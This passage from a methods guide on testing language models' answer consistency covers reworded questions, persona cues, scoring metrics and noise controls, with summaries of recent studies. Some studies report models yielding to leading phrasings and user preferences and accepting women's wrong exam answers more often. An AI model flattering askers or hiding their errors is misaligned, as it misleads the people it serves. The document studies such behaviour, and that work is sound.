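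The survey doesn't show which parts of an answer respondents wanted to keep the same everywhere. Bui and colleagues acknowledge that a choice between two options can't separate medical content from the way a doctor communicates it. Someone who wanted the same diagnosis everywhere but a different bedside manner would still have to pick one option. Language is also a poor guide to where a person lives. The researchers point out that a question in Spanish could come from a physician in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires.

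Their example of osteoporosis suggests a better division. American guidelines assess fracture risk from bone density and a tool with about ten variables, while the tool used in German-speaking countries uses about 50 variables besides bone density, sex and age. A woman's eligibility for treatment might therefore depend on whether she lives in Boston or Berlin, but the drug acts on her bones the same way in both cities. The model should follow the guideline used in her country and give the same account of how the drug works everywhere, whatever language she writes in. Bui and colleagues found no existing test that separates these two kinds of question, and no study of whether consistency or adaptation serves patients better.

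Applying one country's standard everywhere can make good answers look bad. Bui and colleagues describe an evaluation of a chatbot for women in India. The scoring guide penalized dietary advice for not matching a list of fish sold in the United States.

The researchers also put the survey question to 11 language models, telling each to answer as a professional from one of the three fields and countries. With English prompts, the models chose consistency 84% of the time when answering as medical professionals and 80% as language researchers, compared with 54% and 61% among real professionals in those fields. The models came close to the real responses only for anthropologists. They also didn't reproduce the difference between American and German medical professionals. Testers will therefore have to ask clinicians directly what they think should stay fixed.

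### What developers have written down

OpenAI publishes its rules for how its models should behave in the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The revision is organized around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes that value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, so it covers both what the model claims and how confident it says it is.

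OpenAI leaves style much freer. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the company dropped most of its detailed style rules so that models could follow users' preferences more closely. It also added guidance on memories and earlier conversations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that models should use this context without overgeneralizing from it or letting it override the details of a request, and should work it in silently or naturally where possible. A model can adjust its tone without saying so, but if something the man on the all-meat diet said in the spring changes what it tells him about cholesterol, he needs to know that.

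The Model Spec also limits personalization in general. It ranks rules by authority. The lowest rank, "guideline", contains defaults that context or a user's history can override without an explicit request. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) promised that personalization in its own consumer products, including ChatGPT, would never override a principle above that rank. Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found these commitments unchanged. OpenAI encourages but doesn't require other companies that build on its models to follow the same principles, so a tester should examine the finished product as well as the model. The company can also set different rules for different users, such as by age.

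Two other statements concern facts more directly. In March 2026 OpenAI committed never to use system messages, the instructions it adds to a conversation, to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that an August update clarified how models should handle questions with false or unsupported premises, such as one that assumes Redpath died in London.

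Anthropic calls its equivalent document for Claude a constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Rules are easier to turn into pass-or-fail checks than descriptions of good character. But even OpenAI's rules describe how the company wants its models to behave, and OpenAI acknowledges, in a statement quoted by KIberblick, that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

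### A sorting procedure

A tester can apply the following steps to any pair of inputs that differ in wording or in what they reveal about the asker.

1. Write down what an expert would need to know to answer the question, such as a child's weight or the country. If the input leaves it out, the model should ask for it or give a conditional answer.
2. Show an expert the two inputs, but not the model's answers, and ask whether the difference between them changes the correct answer. If it doesn't, require invariance. If it does, write down how the answer should change.
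3. List the core facts that both answers must contain.
4. Collect the answers, convert any units, and compare the assertions. Count a contradiction as a failure, and also count a missing change where step 2 calls for one.
5. Check that both answers contain the core facts and express the same confidence, unless one asker supplied evidence.
6. If the advice differs, look for a relevant difference in what the askers said. If there isn't one, count it as a failure.
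7. Ignore the remaining differences in style.

When the brother and sister ask whether saturated fat raises cholesterol, his all-meat diet doesn't change the correct answer. The model should tell them both, with equal confidence, that saturated fat tends to raise LDL cholesterol, the kind that contributes to heart disease. It may advise only the brother to have a blood test, because his diet is a good reason for one. It fails if it tells him that the link is doubtful but tells her that it is well established.

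Bui and colleagues describe a study that used something like step 2. It added cues about patients' ethnicity to medical exam questions, and a clinician verified that the correct answer stayed the same. If two experts disagree about whether a difference matters, as the medical professionals in the survey did, the tester should leave the question out of the pass-or-fail score and report separately how the answers varied.

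## Testing with reworded questions

The simplest test uses two inputs that differ only in wording. One example in *The Wording Effect* (2026) is a school arithmetic problem about the total thickness of four books on a shelf. The correct answer is 188 mm, and researchers reworded the problem in four ways that didn't change it. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, failed only the version with reorganized sentences, replying that there wasn't enough information.

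In a full test, the tester chooses questions, writes paraphrases, checks that they keep the meaning, asks each one in a new conversation, and identifies the claim in each answer. The tester then scores how well the claims agree and compares that score with the score from repeating identical wording.

### Choosing questions and writing paraphrases

Each question used to test consistency needs a single correct answer. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced ParaRel, an early test with 328 sentence patterns for 38 kinds of fact, such as where someone was born. Its consistency scores exclude facts like which countries share a border, because a model that names Albania as Greece's neighbour in one sentence and Bulgaria in another is right both times.

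The choice of questions also affects how consistent a model appears. To build the multiple-choice test *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) had two models each paraphrase every question, then kept only the questions that a third model, Llama-3.1-8B, reliably got right in only one or two of the three wordings. This left 3,134 of 13,068 general-knowledge questions. Such a set is good for finding weaknesses, but it exaggerates how often ordinary questions cause trouble, especially for Llama-3.1-8B. A hospital that wants to know how a chatbot will answer its patients should start from questions that patients actually ask.

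People or machines can write the paraphrases. For ParaRel, experts collected patterns from earlier datasets and from Wikipedia sentences, added their own, and discarded any they couldn't agree on. A language model can produce thousands of paraphrases cheaply, but they tend to be tidier than what people type. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to write the paraphrases for *Same Question, Different Answers*, and they expect real users' questions to vary more. A tester can combine the two methods by collecting real questions with the same meaning and having a model add wordings that the collection lacks.

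The kind of rewording matters too. In *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026) tested yes/no questions with synonyms, antonyms, and two strengths of agreement-seeking phrases. If "Is this mushroom safe to eat?" is reworded with the synonym "all right" in place of "safe", the answer should stay the same. With the antonym "dangerous", a yes should become a no, so the change tests equivariance and isn't a paraphrase. "This mushroom is safe to eat, isn't it?" has the same correct answer as the original but suggests that the asker hopes for a yes. Takayama and colleagues found that such phrases made many models more likely to say yes, and that antonyms were especially difficult. A tester who combines all these changes into one score won't know which of them the model failed.

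Researchers disagree about which kind of rewording does the most harm. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), restructuring the clauses of an instruction shifted a model's classifications by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings, while using synonyms shifted them by only 3, which could have been chance. But *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026), which covers 23 models, reports that changing words lowered performance on nearly every task, while changing sentence structure had mixed effects, sometimes improving it. Until someone explains the difference, a test should include both kinds of rewording.

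Multiple-choice questions also need their options reordered, because a model may favour whichever option comes first. Choi asked each version of a question with the options in eight different orders, so that he wouldn't mistake such a preference for an effect of the wording.

### Checking that the meaning is the same

If a paraphrase changes the question, a different answer may be correct, so Faghih and colleagues used three automatic filters. They discarded paraphrases that shared 80% or more of their words with the original, since these were hardly reworded. They then had GPT-4.1-mini judge whether the two questions asked for the same information, and had another program check that each question implied the other. People then reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed that the two questions asked exactly the same thing in 92% to 98% of cases.

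Even a small share of bad paraphrases can affect many questions. If 5% of paraphrases change the question's meaning and each question has five paraphrases, about 23% of the questions (1 − 0.95⁵) will have at least one bad one. A perfect model could then appear inconsistent on any of those questions. Elazar and colleagues, who also used human checkers, mixed in sentences that were not paraphrases to catch checkers who weren't reading carefully.

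Opinion questions are especially hard to reword without changing their meaning. For *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) used a model to help write 200 opinion questions and five paraphrases of each. One of the two researchers reviewed all 1,000 paraphrases and corrected about 7%. In their published example, the original question is whether higher education should be free for students, and one paraphrase is about support for "publicly funded college education for all citizens". Someone could want the state to fund colleges and still think students should pay part of the cost. It helps to ask checkers whether any sensible person could answer the two versions differently.

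### Asking the questions and extracting the answers

Each wording needs its own conversation with stored memory switched off. If an earlier answer of "Edinburgh" is still in the conversation, the model may simply repeat it, or it may treat the second question as a sign that the first answer was wrong. Many researchers also set the temperature to zero, which should make the model always choose the most probable next word. This makes the effect of wording easier to isolate, but a tester who wants to know what the public receives should also run the test at the product's normal setting.

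Researchers like multiple-choice questions because a program can score the answers without any judgment. But users seldom offer a chatbot four options. In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*, Song, Chakraborty and colleagues found that five models' performance differed significantly between multiple-choice, true/false and written answers.

A model that says yes to "Do you approve?" may approve, or it may favour the word "yes" or the option printed first. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these possibilities by also asking "Do you oppose?", swapping the printed order and changing the labels. Over 1.35 million trials with ten recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models, the largest apparent biases came almost entirely from the word and its position. Huang also let the models answer 20 moral dilemmas in free text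 and had a second model record each decision. Recording models from two families agreed 99.3% of the time, so free-text answers can be scored reliably, at least when they give a clear decision.

For a factual question, the second model should record the assertion, such as "place of death: London", as well as whether it is right. Faghih and colleagues labelled factual answers correct, incorrect or not attempted. Under that scheme, if a model gives one asker London and another Southampton, and both are wrong, both answers are labelled incorrect and the results don't show the contradiction.

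### Scoring agreement

Suppose a model answers five wordings of a question with A, A, A, A and B. Six of the ten possible pairs of answers match, so pairwise agreement is 60%. Four of the five answers match the most common one, so majority agreement is 80%. Strict agreement requires all five to match, so it is 0. The table gives the three scores for other patterns of answers.

| Answers to five wordings | Pairwise | Majority | Strict |
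|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A, A, A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A, A, A, A, B | 60% | 80% | 0% |
| A, A, A, B, B | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| A, B, C, D, E | 0% | 20% | 0% |

The three scores can rank two models in opposite orders. A model that gives the same answer to four of the five wordings of every question, and a different answer to the fifth, scores 60% on pairwise agreement, 80% on majority agreement and 0% on strict agreement. A model that gives five matching answers to half the questions and five different answers to the rest scores 50%, 60% and 50%. The first model ranks higher by pairwise and majority agreement, and the second by strict agreement. Pairwise agreement is the most useful of the three for estimating how often two people asking the same question would get contradictory answers.

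Strict agreement also falls as the tester adds wordings. If each wording independently has a 95% chance of producing the model's usual answer, five wordings will all produce it about 77% of the time, but 20 will do so only about 36% of the time. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) put 138 questions about the ordinary meaning of words to 15 models in nine versions each, some with the options reversed or a negation added. The verdict stayed the same across all nine versions in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and question. That figure doesn't show whether the typical model changed its verdict once or four times.

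Agreement can also look high because a model gives nearly everything the same answer. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

If a model says yes to 95% of questions, its answers to the original and reworded versions would match 90.5% of the time even if they didn't depend on what was asked. A match rate of 93% would therefore give it a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of only 0.26. For a model that says yes half the time, the same match rate would give a kappa of 0.86.

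Alhetelah and Ahmad told five models to answer only yes, no or neither. DeepSeek Reasoner had the highest majority agreement, about 91%, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at about 90%, had the highest kappa, 0.67, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA 3 70B had kappas of only 0.31. The researchers interpret these low kappas as a sign that the two models are more sensitive to wording. But both models may have repeated the same answer, such as yes, for most questions, which would also explain why they agreed with each other 92.9% of the time. A table of how often each model said yes would help show which explanation is right.

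Other scores measure only how often the model is right. The crudest compares the model's accuracy on the whole test under each wording. Suppose the model gets 60 of 100 questions right in one wording and 60 in another, but only 20 of them in both. Its accuracy is the same under both wordings, even though it was right in one and wrong in the other on 80 questions.

XParaCon, the score Choi devised for RoParQ, would catch this because it works question by question. For each question, Choi measures how often the model is right under each of the three wordings, across the eight option orders. He takes the standard deviation of those three accuracies, a measure of how far apart they are, and averages it over all the questions:

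XParaCon = −log₂(average standard deviation).

A higher score means more consistency, and each extra point means half the average spread. On general knowledge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 3.43 and Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.19, which correspond to average spreads of about 9 and 22 percentage points.

XParaCon can miss changes in a model's answers because it tracks only accuracy. If the right answer is A, and the model chooses B under one wording and C under another, its accuracy is zero both times, so it scores as perfectly stable. Only 34% of Mistral-7B's answers to RoParQ's mathematics questions were right, against 74% for Llama-3.1-8B, but Mistral had the better XParaCon score, 2.73 to 1.92. That score can't show whether Mistral kept repeating one wrong answer or switched between several.

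Some testers compare whole texts using embeddings instead of extracting assertions. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and the lists for texts with similar meanings should point in similar directions. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the directions are identical. A simple version counts words. "Adults should take no more than 4 grams a day" and the same sentence with "40" share nine of their ten words, so their cosine is 0.9. "The daily limit for a grown person is 4000 milligrams" gives the correct dose but shares only the word "a" with the first sentence, so it scores 0.1. Modern embeddings would score the last sentence as similar to the first, but they can still place the tenfold overdose very close to the correct dose, so they are better for finding answers on different subjects than for finding one wrong number.

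### Comparing with identical wording

A model's answers to reworded questions would sometimes differ even if wording made no difference. Gan, Dong and Li (2026), in *BiAxisBias*, asked eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, whether they agreed with 200 statements expressing stereotypes. They set the temperature to zero and used five equivalent wordings. In 17.1% of cases, the model changed its answer at least once. When they sent identical wording three times, the answer still changed in 6.3% of cases.

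Those two figures can't be compared fairly, because five answers have more chances to differ than three. Gan and colleagues therefore took every set of three wordings and found an average of 10.5% for the same questions. Rewording thus added about 4 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1 to 7.5. More than half of the apparent sensitivity to wording was noise.

In other tests, rewording a question mattered much more than repeating it. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports that, with four models at temperature zero, repeating a question changed whether the answer was correct in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases, while rewording it did so in up to 16.4%.

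The amount of noise depends on the model, so a tester can't reuse a figure from someone else's test. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) had models predict people's survey answers, sent each request ten times, and scored the results with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 0.97, but GPT-5.4-mini scored only 0.60 on one of the two survey items.

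A convenient design is to ask the model five wordings of a question, twice each. The ten answers make 45 pairs, of which five have identical wording and 40 have different wordings. If 96% of the identically worded pairs match but only 88% of the others do, rewording accounts for 8 percentage points of disagreement. The two rates are comparable because each measures agreement between two answers.

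A model that gives the same answer every time to one wording of a question may give a different answer when the question is reworded. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), researchers asked models to pick 20 genes from the same data with two similar instructions. Some models gave nearly the same list each time they were given the same instruction, but very different lists when the instruction changed. The models may have been partly right to change their lists, because one instruction stressed statistical significance and the other the size of the effect.

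### What the tests have found

The best model that Elazar and colleagues tested in 2021 was a version of Google's BERT, which fills in missing words. It gave the same answer to both wordings in 61.1% of pairs. It was right 48.1% of the time with a standard wording, but right under every wording for only 29.5% of the facts. In the same study, a program that always gave the most common answer for each kind of fact was 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate.

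Faghih and colleagues tested 13 later models, up to GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3, on factual and mathematical questions. Rewording usually changed overall accuracy by no more than 5 percentage points, but on some tests a model gave conflicting answers to different wordings of as many as 47% of the questions.

GPT-3.5 was right on 9.1% of a set of hard factual questions in their original wording, and on 6.8% when the researchers took its most common result across all the wordings. The two results differed for 21.8% of the questions. GPT-3.5 can have been right in only one of the two cases for at most 15.9% of them (9.1 + 6.8), so for at least 5.9% it switched between giving a wrong answer and declining to answer. Declining is much less harmful than giving contradictory answers, so a tester should count the two separately.

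Tests of the newest models have dealt more with opinions and personal choices than with facts. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, put 20 decisions, such as what to name a cat, to 106 models released up to early October 2026. He compared the neutral question "Is Luna the better choice?" with "Luna is the better choice, right?" and a version ending in "maybe?" Older models tended to agree slightly more with the "right?" version than with the neutral question, and newer ones agreed less. Agreement changed by +4 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, −28 for GPT-6.1 Sol and −32 for Claude Fable 5.

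The newest models have not all learned to resist leading questions. Claude Fable 5, for example, agreed 14 points more often when the sentence ended in "maybe?" than when the question was neutral. When the asker wrote "I've settled on Luna" before the neutral question, agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models.

The choice of neutral question also affects the result. When Parikh used "Should I go with Luna?" as the neutral question, agreement with the corresponding statement ending in "right?" was an average of 17 points lower. When the neutral question gave both possible cat names, the drop was only 1.4 points. He suggests comparing "right?" with "maybe?" in the same sentence, which needs no neutral question. His results don't contradict those of Takayama and colleagues, who used different questions and models, but they mean that "models say yes to leading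 questions" is too simple.

All these tests use typical rewordings. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) instead trained a model to find paraphrases that produce wrong answers. Stronger models failed less often on any one paraphrase, but the search still found wordings that made them answer incorrectly, which an ordinary test could easily miss.

### Errors that change and errors that persist

A test with reworded questions can also show which errors people could catch by comparing answers. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) use the term "prompt multiplicity" for when different prompts give similar overall accuracy but different answers to individual questions. They use "ambiguity" for the share of questions whose answer changes at least once. They count a question as stable if two randomly chosen prompts have at least an 80% chance of producing the same answer, which with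 20 prompts means that at least 18 must produce the same answer. A wrong answer to a stable question is a persistent error, which is close to what this reference calls a self-consistent error.

Two models with the same accuracy can make different kinds of error. On a set of medical exam questions, Llama2-13B-Chat was right 34.8% of the time and Llama3-8B-Instruct 34.6%, but the first changed its answer at least once on 60.5% of the questions and the second on only 31.0%. On a question about a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease, Llama3-8B chose different drugs as the order of the options changed. Llama3-8B-Instruct chose tetracycline every time, although tetracycline has known risks in pregnancy and the right answer was amoxicillin.

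Persistent errors were most common on a test built around popular misconceptions. Llama3-8B-Instruct kept naming Rosa Parks as the first person in the US civil rights movement to refuse to give up her bus seat to a white passenger, though Claudette Colvin had done so nine months earlier. Ganesh and colleagues also examined four methods that use signs of a model's uncertainty to detect false answers. These methods were better at separating stable answers from unstable ones than at separating true answers from false ones.

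The study's results provide little evidence of how people's own phrasing affects current models, because Ganesh and colleagues tested older models and mostly shuffled answer options or worked examples rather than rewording questions. They did paraphrase some datasets, but for the main one of these they didn't check that the meaning stayed the same. The distinction between the two kinds of error is still useful, and a tester can apply it to any set of reworded questions whose correct answers are known.

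As models become more consistent, persistent errors may make up a growing share of their mistakes. In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked models the same multiple-choice questions ten times in identical words. At a low temperature, Llama-3.3-70B gave the same answer at least nine times on 98% of the questions, and that answer was wrong on 18% of all questions. Its answers varied more on only about 2% of the questions, so asking again would have exposed very few of its errors, though rewording the questions might expose more.

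### How the test goes wrong

A faulty paraphrase usually produces results that differ from those of the other wordings across many questions or several unrelated models. *AfriSyCo* (2026) tested whether models accept a claim that the user endorses. Qwen3-8B chose the endorsed answer 70.8% of the time with one prompt in Twi, a language of Ghana, but only 4.2% of the time with a paraphrase of it. The researchers concluded that the paraphrase had measured something different. When one wording's results stand out like this, people who haven't seen them should check the wording again. If they reject it, the tester must drop it for every model, not just the one that did badly on it.

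If the program that extracts assertions is at fault, a person who reads the answers will see that they don't contradict each other. For example, the program may have counted "10 p.m." and "22:00" as different times. It can also miss real contradictions, so the tester should read a random sample of the matching answers as well as the conflicting ones.

A model sometimes scores higher on the original wording of a question than on nearly all its paraphrases. GPT-4.1 solved 94.0% of a well-known set of school mathematics problems as published, but averaged 89.7% across different wordings. The model may have seen the published problems in training, or the paraphrases may be harder to follow. A tester can distinguish these explanations by writing new problems and rewording those. If the gap disappears, the model had probably memorized the published versions.

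A small difference between two models may be due to chance. If a model contradicts itself on 10% of 100 questions, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points. Writing 20 paraphrases of each question instead of five will hardly reduce that margin, because the test still covers only 100 questions. With 400 questions, it falls to about 3 points.

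## Testing with different askers

Suppose a chatbot gives pharmacists the right maximum dose of a painkiller and gives everyone else the same wrong one. Rewording the question won't expose the error if the tester always asks as the same person, and the pharmacists will see nothing to report. To find the error, testers have to keep the wording the same and change what they tell the model about the person asking.

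The tester chooses a trait that shouldn't affect the answer, such as occupation, and decides how the model will learn of it. The tester then asks every question several times as each persona, starting a new conversation each time. If the answers to different personas disagree more often than repeated answers to the same persona, the trait affects the answers.

### Choosing a trait and a way to convey it

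Which trait to change depends on what the tester is worried about. Someone who wants to know whether errors would go unseen by the people best able to notice them can compare the answers given to pharmacists and bus drivers. It is best to change one trait at a time, but this can be difficult. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues, 2026; not the paper by Faghih and colleagues with the same main title) used twelve invented people who wanted to stop smoking. The middle-aged novice was an office manager who had smoked a pack a day for 15 years, and the expert of the same age was a lung specialist who smoked in secret. If the two get different advice, the reason could be their expertise, their jobs or their smoking, so the researchers don't attribute the difference to expertise alone.

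The model can learn of a trait in at least five ways, and each brings something else with it.

| How the model learns of the trait | Example | What else may change |
|---|---|---|
| Stated description | "I'm a pharmacist." | The model may think the asker wants an answer meant for pharmacists |
| Name | "My name is Tyrone." | A name may also suggest age or social class |
| Dialect | "I done had a headache for two days." | The wording of the question |
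| Earlier conversation | A discussion of car repairs | The subject and length of the conversation |
| Stored memory | A note that the user is a pharmacist | Whatever else the company's software adds |

These methods can lead to different conclusions about the same model. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of conveying gender, ethnicity or age, using more than ten million responses from seven models. It made 24 comparisons for each method, one for each combination of a trait and a set of questions. When the user's message stated the trait outright, the answers differed significantly between groups in 20 of the 24 comparisons. When the developer's instructions contained only a name, they differed significantly in one. When the model saw a real person's earlier conversation, the most natural of the six methods, they differed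 significantly in nine. In seven of those nine, no other method found exactly the same differences.

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, reached a similar result with 14.8 million prompts that asked for medical, legal or salary advice. They measured how much each demographic cue shifted the answer to each question, compared with no cue. The shifts for Black and White askers were very similar when the kind of cue was the same (a correlation of about 0.98), but less similar within one group when the kinds of cue differed (about 0.66). So the kind of cue affected the answers more than the asker's race did. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, the newest of their three models, some cues made the answers look more favourable to Black askers and others less favourable. A tester should therefore try several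 kinds of cue before concluding that a model treats one group worse than another.

Tonneau and colleagues signaled dialect by translating the whole prompt into African American English, and the resulting shifts had little in common with those from other cues. But translation also rewords the question, and any rewording can change a model's answer. As a control, the tester should add a paraphrase in standard English and count only the disagreement beyond what the paraphrase causes.

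An introduction can change an answer regardless of what it says about the asker. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, asked five models 50 harmless medical questions, either with no introduction or as a patient, a physician or a pharmacology researcher. All three introductions made the answers about 45% longer. A tester who compared the physician only with an anonymous asker might have concluded that the answers were longer because the asker was a doctor, although patients got longer answers too. So testers need to compare personas with each other as well as with no persona.

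### Measuring the noise with twins

Auditors of search engines learned to separate personalization from noise long before chatbots became popular. In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, which extends their 2013 study, Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017) paid 200 Google users to run a list of searches through the researchers' server. For each search, the server simultaneously sent the same query from two new control accounts. These accounts had almost no history, so any difference between their results had to be noise. Participants' results differed from the control accounts' results more often than the control accounts' results differed from each other. The excess was personalization, which averaged 11.7% of results on Google and 15.8% on Bing, where the study had 100 participants.

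Hannák and colleagues also had to keep one search from affecting the next. Someone in Boston who searched for "hawaii" and then for the clothing chain Urban Outfitters got results for shops in Hawaii. The effect vanished after ten minutes, so their scripts waited eleven minutes between searches. A chatbot that stores memories can carry information over for months, so the tester has to delete the memories or use a fresh account instead of waiting. It also helps to send the questions for all the personas at about the same time, in case the company changes the model during the test.

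A tester can measure how much a chatbot's answers vary by chance by asking each question several times as the same persona. Suppose a tester asks a model 200 health questions, each five times as a nurse and five times as a builder. Each question gives 20 pairs of answers to the same persona (ten for the nurse and ten for the builder) and 25 mixed pairs, with one answer to each persona. Across all 200 questions, 92% of the same-persona pairs agree, compared with 86% of the mixed pairs, so changing the persona adds 6 percentage points of disagreement. A tester who had asked only once as each persona would have seen about 14% disagreement and attributed all of it to the change of persona, though more than half of it was chance variation.

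To check whether the 6-point difference is due to chance, the tester can shuffle the labels "nurse" and "builder" among the ten answers to each question and recalculate the difference. If only a few of 1,000 such shuffles produce a difference of 6 points or more, the trait very probably matters.

The same 6 points can describe very different models. If pᵢ is the probability that the nurse gets answer i to a question, and qᵢ is the probability that the builder gets it, the expected difference between the two rates of agreement for that question is

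½ Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)².

This measure equals 1 on a question where the nurse always gets one answer and the builder always gets another. It equals 0.25 where the nurse always gets the same answer and the builder gets that answer half the time and one other answer the rest of the time. If the model treats them alike on all other questions, an average of 6 points could come from opposite answers on 6% of the questions or from this partial difference on 24%. Opposite answers on a few questions are easier to investigate and may be more dangerous, so the tester should look at the results for each question before deciding what to do.

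### Testing who gets the right answers

Rates of agreement don't show whether the nurse or the builder gets the better answers. If the correct answers are known, the tester can find out by looking only at the questions on which one was right and the other wrong. Suppose each persona asks 1,000 questions once. On 60 of them only the nurse gets the right answer, and on 30 only the builder does. If the model favoured neither, each of these 90 questions would be as likely to go one way as the other, so the tester would expect about 45 of each. McNemar's test measures how far the result is from an even split:

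(60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 10.

Chance alone would give a statistic at least this high only about 0.2% of the time (p ≈ 0.002), so the model probably favours the nurse. Its accuracy is only 3 percentage points higher for her, although the answers to 9% of the questions changed between right and wrong. If those 90 questions had split evenly, the statistic would have been zero, but just as many answers would have changed. The tester should therefore report the number of changes as well as the test result.

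The more personas a tester compares, the more differences will appear by chance. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of personas by sex, ethnicity or type of migrant, using questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. With four models and 18 subjects, there were 720 comparisons, and about 36 could have passed a 5% significance threshold by chance. Only five did, and only two remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

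That result is weaker evidence of equal treatment than it looks, because the researchers gave the persona to the model, with instructions such as "You are a female", rather than to the asker. When they described the asker instead, and had the model judge whether the asker's own exam answers were correct, several differences between men and women were significant. In each of these cases, the model accepted women's answers more often than men's, even when the answers were wrong, so it was less likely to tell women about their mistakes.

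The differences were larger still when the asker wanted advice on what salary to request. Of 400 comparisons, 111 were significant, and some of the suggested salaries were substantially lower for women than for men. Weeber and colleagues found a similar contrast within medicine, where personas got significantly different answers in 10 of 18 comparisons when they asked whether to see a doctor, but in only 6 of 18 when they asked whether a medical claim was true. Exam questions may miss these differences, so a test of whether a product treats people alike should include requests for the kinds of advice its users seek.

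### Different facts for different people

In the main ConsistencyAI experiment, in November 2025, Banyas and colleagues gave 25 models descriptions of 100 synthetic Americans and asked for five facts on each of 15 topics, such as gun control, abortion and housing costs. They then used embeddings to measure how similar each model's answers were across personas. The average scores ranged from 0.67 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for xAI's Grok-4, with a mean of 0.86.

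Similarity also varied by topic, from 0.92 for answers about the US trade deficit to 0.82 for answers about housing costs. Banyas and colleagues suggest that this is because the government publishes standard monthly trade figures, while its house price index contains thousands of variables for different regions and periods. A model can therefore give two people different but correct figures for housing without reacting to who they are.

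To find out how much of the variation came from the personas, the researchers had each model answer one question, about the health effects of genetically modified food, 100 times for the same persona. In 20 of the 25 models, answers varied more across personas than across these repeats. If personas had no effect and each model were equally likely to vary more or less across personas, 20 or more models would vary more only about once in 500 experiments. But when the researchers compared only the organizations and other entities named in the answers, just 14 models varied more across personas, and 14 or more would do so by chance about a third of the time. The personas seem to have changed what the answers emphasized more than which agencies and institutions they named.

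The control is the weakest part of the study because it covers only one topic and one persona. A model might give consistent answers about genetically modified food and inconsistent ones about housing costs, no matter who asks. Across all the models, the food question scored 0.87 in the main experiment, slightly above the average for all topics. Comparing a model's control score with its average over 15 topics would therefore make personas look a little more influential than they are. Repeating all 15 questions for perhaps ten of the personas would fix this with a modest amount of extra testing.

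A model can score low on ConsistencyAI without contradicting itself. Asked about the causes of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, a Qwen model told one persona that Arab leaders had rejected the UN's partition plan, and told another that Jewish and Arab nationalists had both sought self-determination in the same territory. Both statements are true, though they leave different impressions. The lowest score on any topic, 0.49 for Mistral Medium 3.1 on this question, partly reflects empty or invalid responses. Anyone using ConsistencyAI to look for errors would have to extract the assertions from the responses and check them for contradictions.

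Banyas and colleagues also grouped similar answers and checked which personas had received them. When personas asked whether the US-Mexico border was secure, Qwen3-Max opened with facts about either enforcement or geography. The enforcement group was 39 years old on average and 51% female, and the geography group was 21 on average and 64% female. If the 100 personas split about evenly between the two groups, the difference in sex could easily be chance, but the difference in age is much less likely to be. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its youngest personas a separate kind of answer that used analogies, such as comparing border documents to a library card. That is a reasonable way to talk to a child, but it's hard to see why a 21-year-old's answer should open with geography and a 39-year-old's with enforcement.

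### Right answers lost to irrelevant details

In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough test of whether personas change right answers into wrong ones. They took up to 1,000 questions from each of five datasets and removed any that might have a subjective answer. Six models then answered the rest, with and without a sentence describing the asker. Some descriptions fitted the question. For example, a person asking where the German physician Jürgen Aschoff studied medicine might be training to study biological rhythms, which was Aschoff's field. The researchers picked others at random from a public collection, so the same question might come from an aspiring shipbroker.

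The table gives the percentage of right answers for two of the models on three of the datasets: ordinary trivia (TriviaQA), biomedical research questions (PubMedQA) and short questions about obscure facts (SimpleQA).

| Dataset and model | No persona | On-topic | Random | Sceptical | Credulous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Claude Sonnet 3 | 87.6 | 85.5 | 60.0 | 78.3 | 49.4 |
| TriviaQA, Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 92.8 | 92.9 | 92.3 | 91.2 | 92.3 |
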